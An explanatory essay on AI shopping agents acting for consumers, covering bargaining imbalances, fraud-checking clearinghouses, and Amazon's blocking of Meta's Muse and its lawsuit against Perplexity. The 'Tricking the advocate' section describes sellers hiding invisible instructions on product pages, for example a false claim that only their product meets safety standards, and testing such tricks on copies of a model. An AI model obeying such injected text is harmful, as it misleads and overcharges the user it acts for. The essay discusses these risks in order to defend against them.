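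Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of equal ability. This might work between two people trading a bike. It's less useful against a large shop, which can afford the best model and has no reason to use a weaker one when a customer asks. A user whose agent refused to deal with any stronger agent would have few places to shop.

Public funding for models and computing power would help more, since a customer only needs an advocate good enough that a better one would gain little. Research on depth of mentalising suggests that extra levels of reasoning soon stop adding much, so there may be such a threshold. But a seller could keep its advantage through better information about the market, even if both sides' models reasoned equally well.

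Some people would have better AI advocates than others, but that isn't a decisive objection to having them. Rich people already have accountants and lawyers, and a cheap advocate could reduce that advantage. The objection is stronger if shops raise their opening prices because they expect everyone to bring an advocate, since people without one would then pay more than they do now.

### Tricking the advocate

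Sellers would also have a reason to influence the advocates. Anthropic warns of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a seller could use text invisible to people on a product page to tell agents that its machine is the only one that meets safety standards, and an agent might follow it. Sellers could also use subtler methods, such as replying first to agents that favour the first offer.

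An advocate is in some ways harder to manipulate than its user. It doesn't get lonely or tired, and it can recheck a claim with the same care at any hour. But millions of users may rely on copies of the same model, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on them all. If the model is openly available, auditors can test it for loyalty, but a seller can also try thousands of approaches on its own copy before using the best one on customers.

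Kapoor and colleagues propose clearinghouses, independent services that would handle agents' transactions much as payment networks handle card payments. A clearinghouse could look for fraud, block agents that tried to manipulate others and give victims a way to seek compensation. Because it would handle many purchases, it would need strict rules about what data it could keep. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would perform only one function.

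Users can limit the damage by giving an advocate only the access it needs for a task. An agent that can compare prices but not make payments may still recommend a bad product, but it can't spend the user's money. Patrick Wardle, a security expert quoted by ABC News, advises against installing Muse, because attackers who got into a user's computer could use Muse's access to take over the user's "digital life".

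### When shops refuse to deal with agents

An advocate can't help much if sellers block it. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant from its shop, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

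Amazon had already sued another company, Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop in users' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law, arguing that the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. In March 2026 a district court agreed and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues.

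On 4 August a federal appeals court reversed that decision. The court reasoned that the federal law "contemplates access by a person" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2026). According to the EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position, the court held that Perplexity was unlikely to be liable because users operate the tool.

The ruling makes it harder to treat a user's agent as a hacker, but it doesn't oblige a shop to serve one. Amazon blocked Muse about seven weeks later. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents, and perhaps to make platforms provide a technical connection for authorised agents. They compare this to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

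Shops have some legitimate reasons to object. Amazon complained that Perplexity's assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. Credentials would deal with the first complaint, and running the advocate on the user's device would deal with much of the second. But shops also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because agents that compare prices and ignore advertising make it harder to influence what customers buy. A right of access should let shops turn away agents for being insecure, but not just for bargaining well.

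Meta is trying to solve the access problem by working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, a common standard for how people's agents deal securely with businesses' agents. Meta's finance chief expects adoption to be uneven because businesses don't want to lose their direct relationship with customers. The standard could help every advocate if any agent could use it on equal terms, but if it worked best for Muse, it would strengthen the kind of platform agent that Kapoor and colleagues want to avoid.

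A right of access would also have to cover prices. Otherwise, a shop could admit every agent but quote higher prices to those that shared less about their users, which would make people pay to keep their information private.
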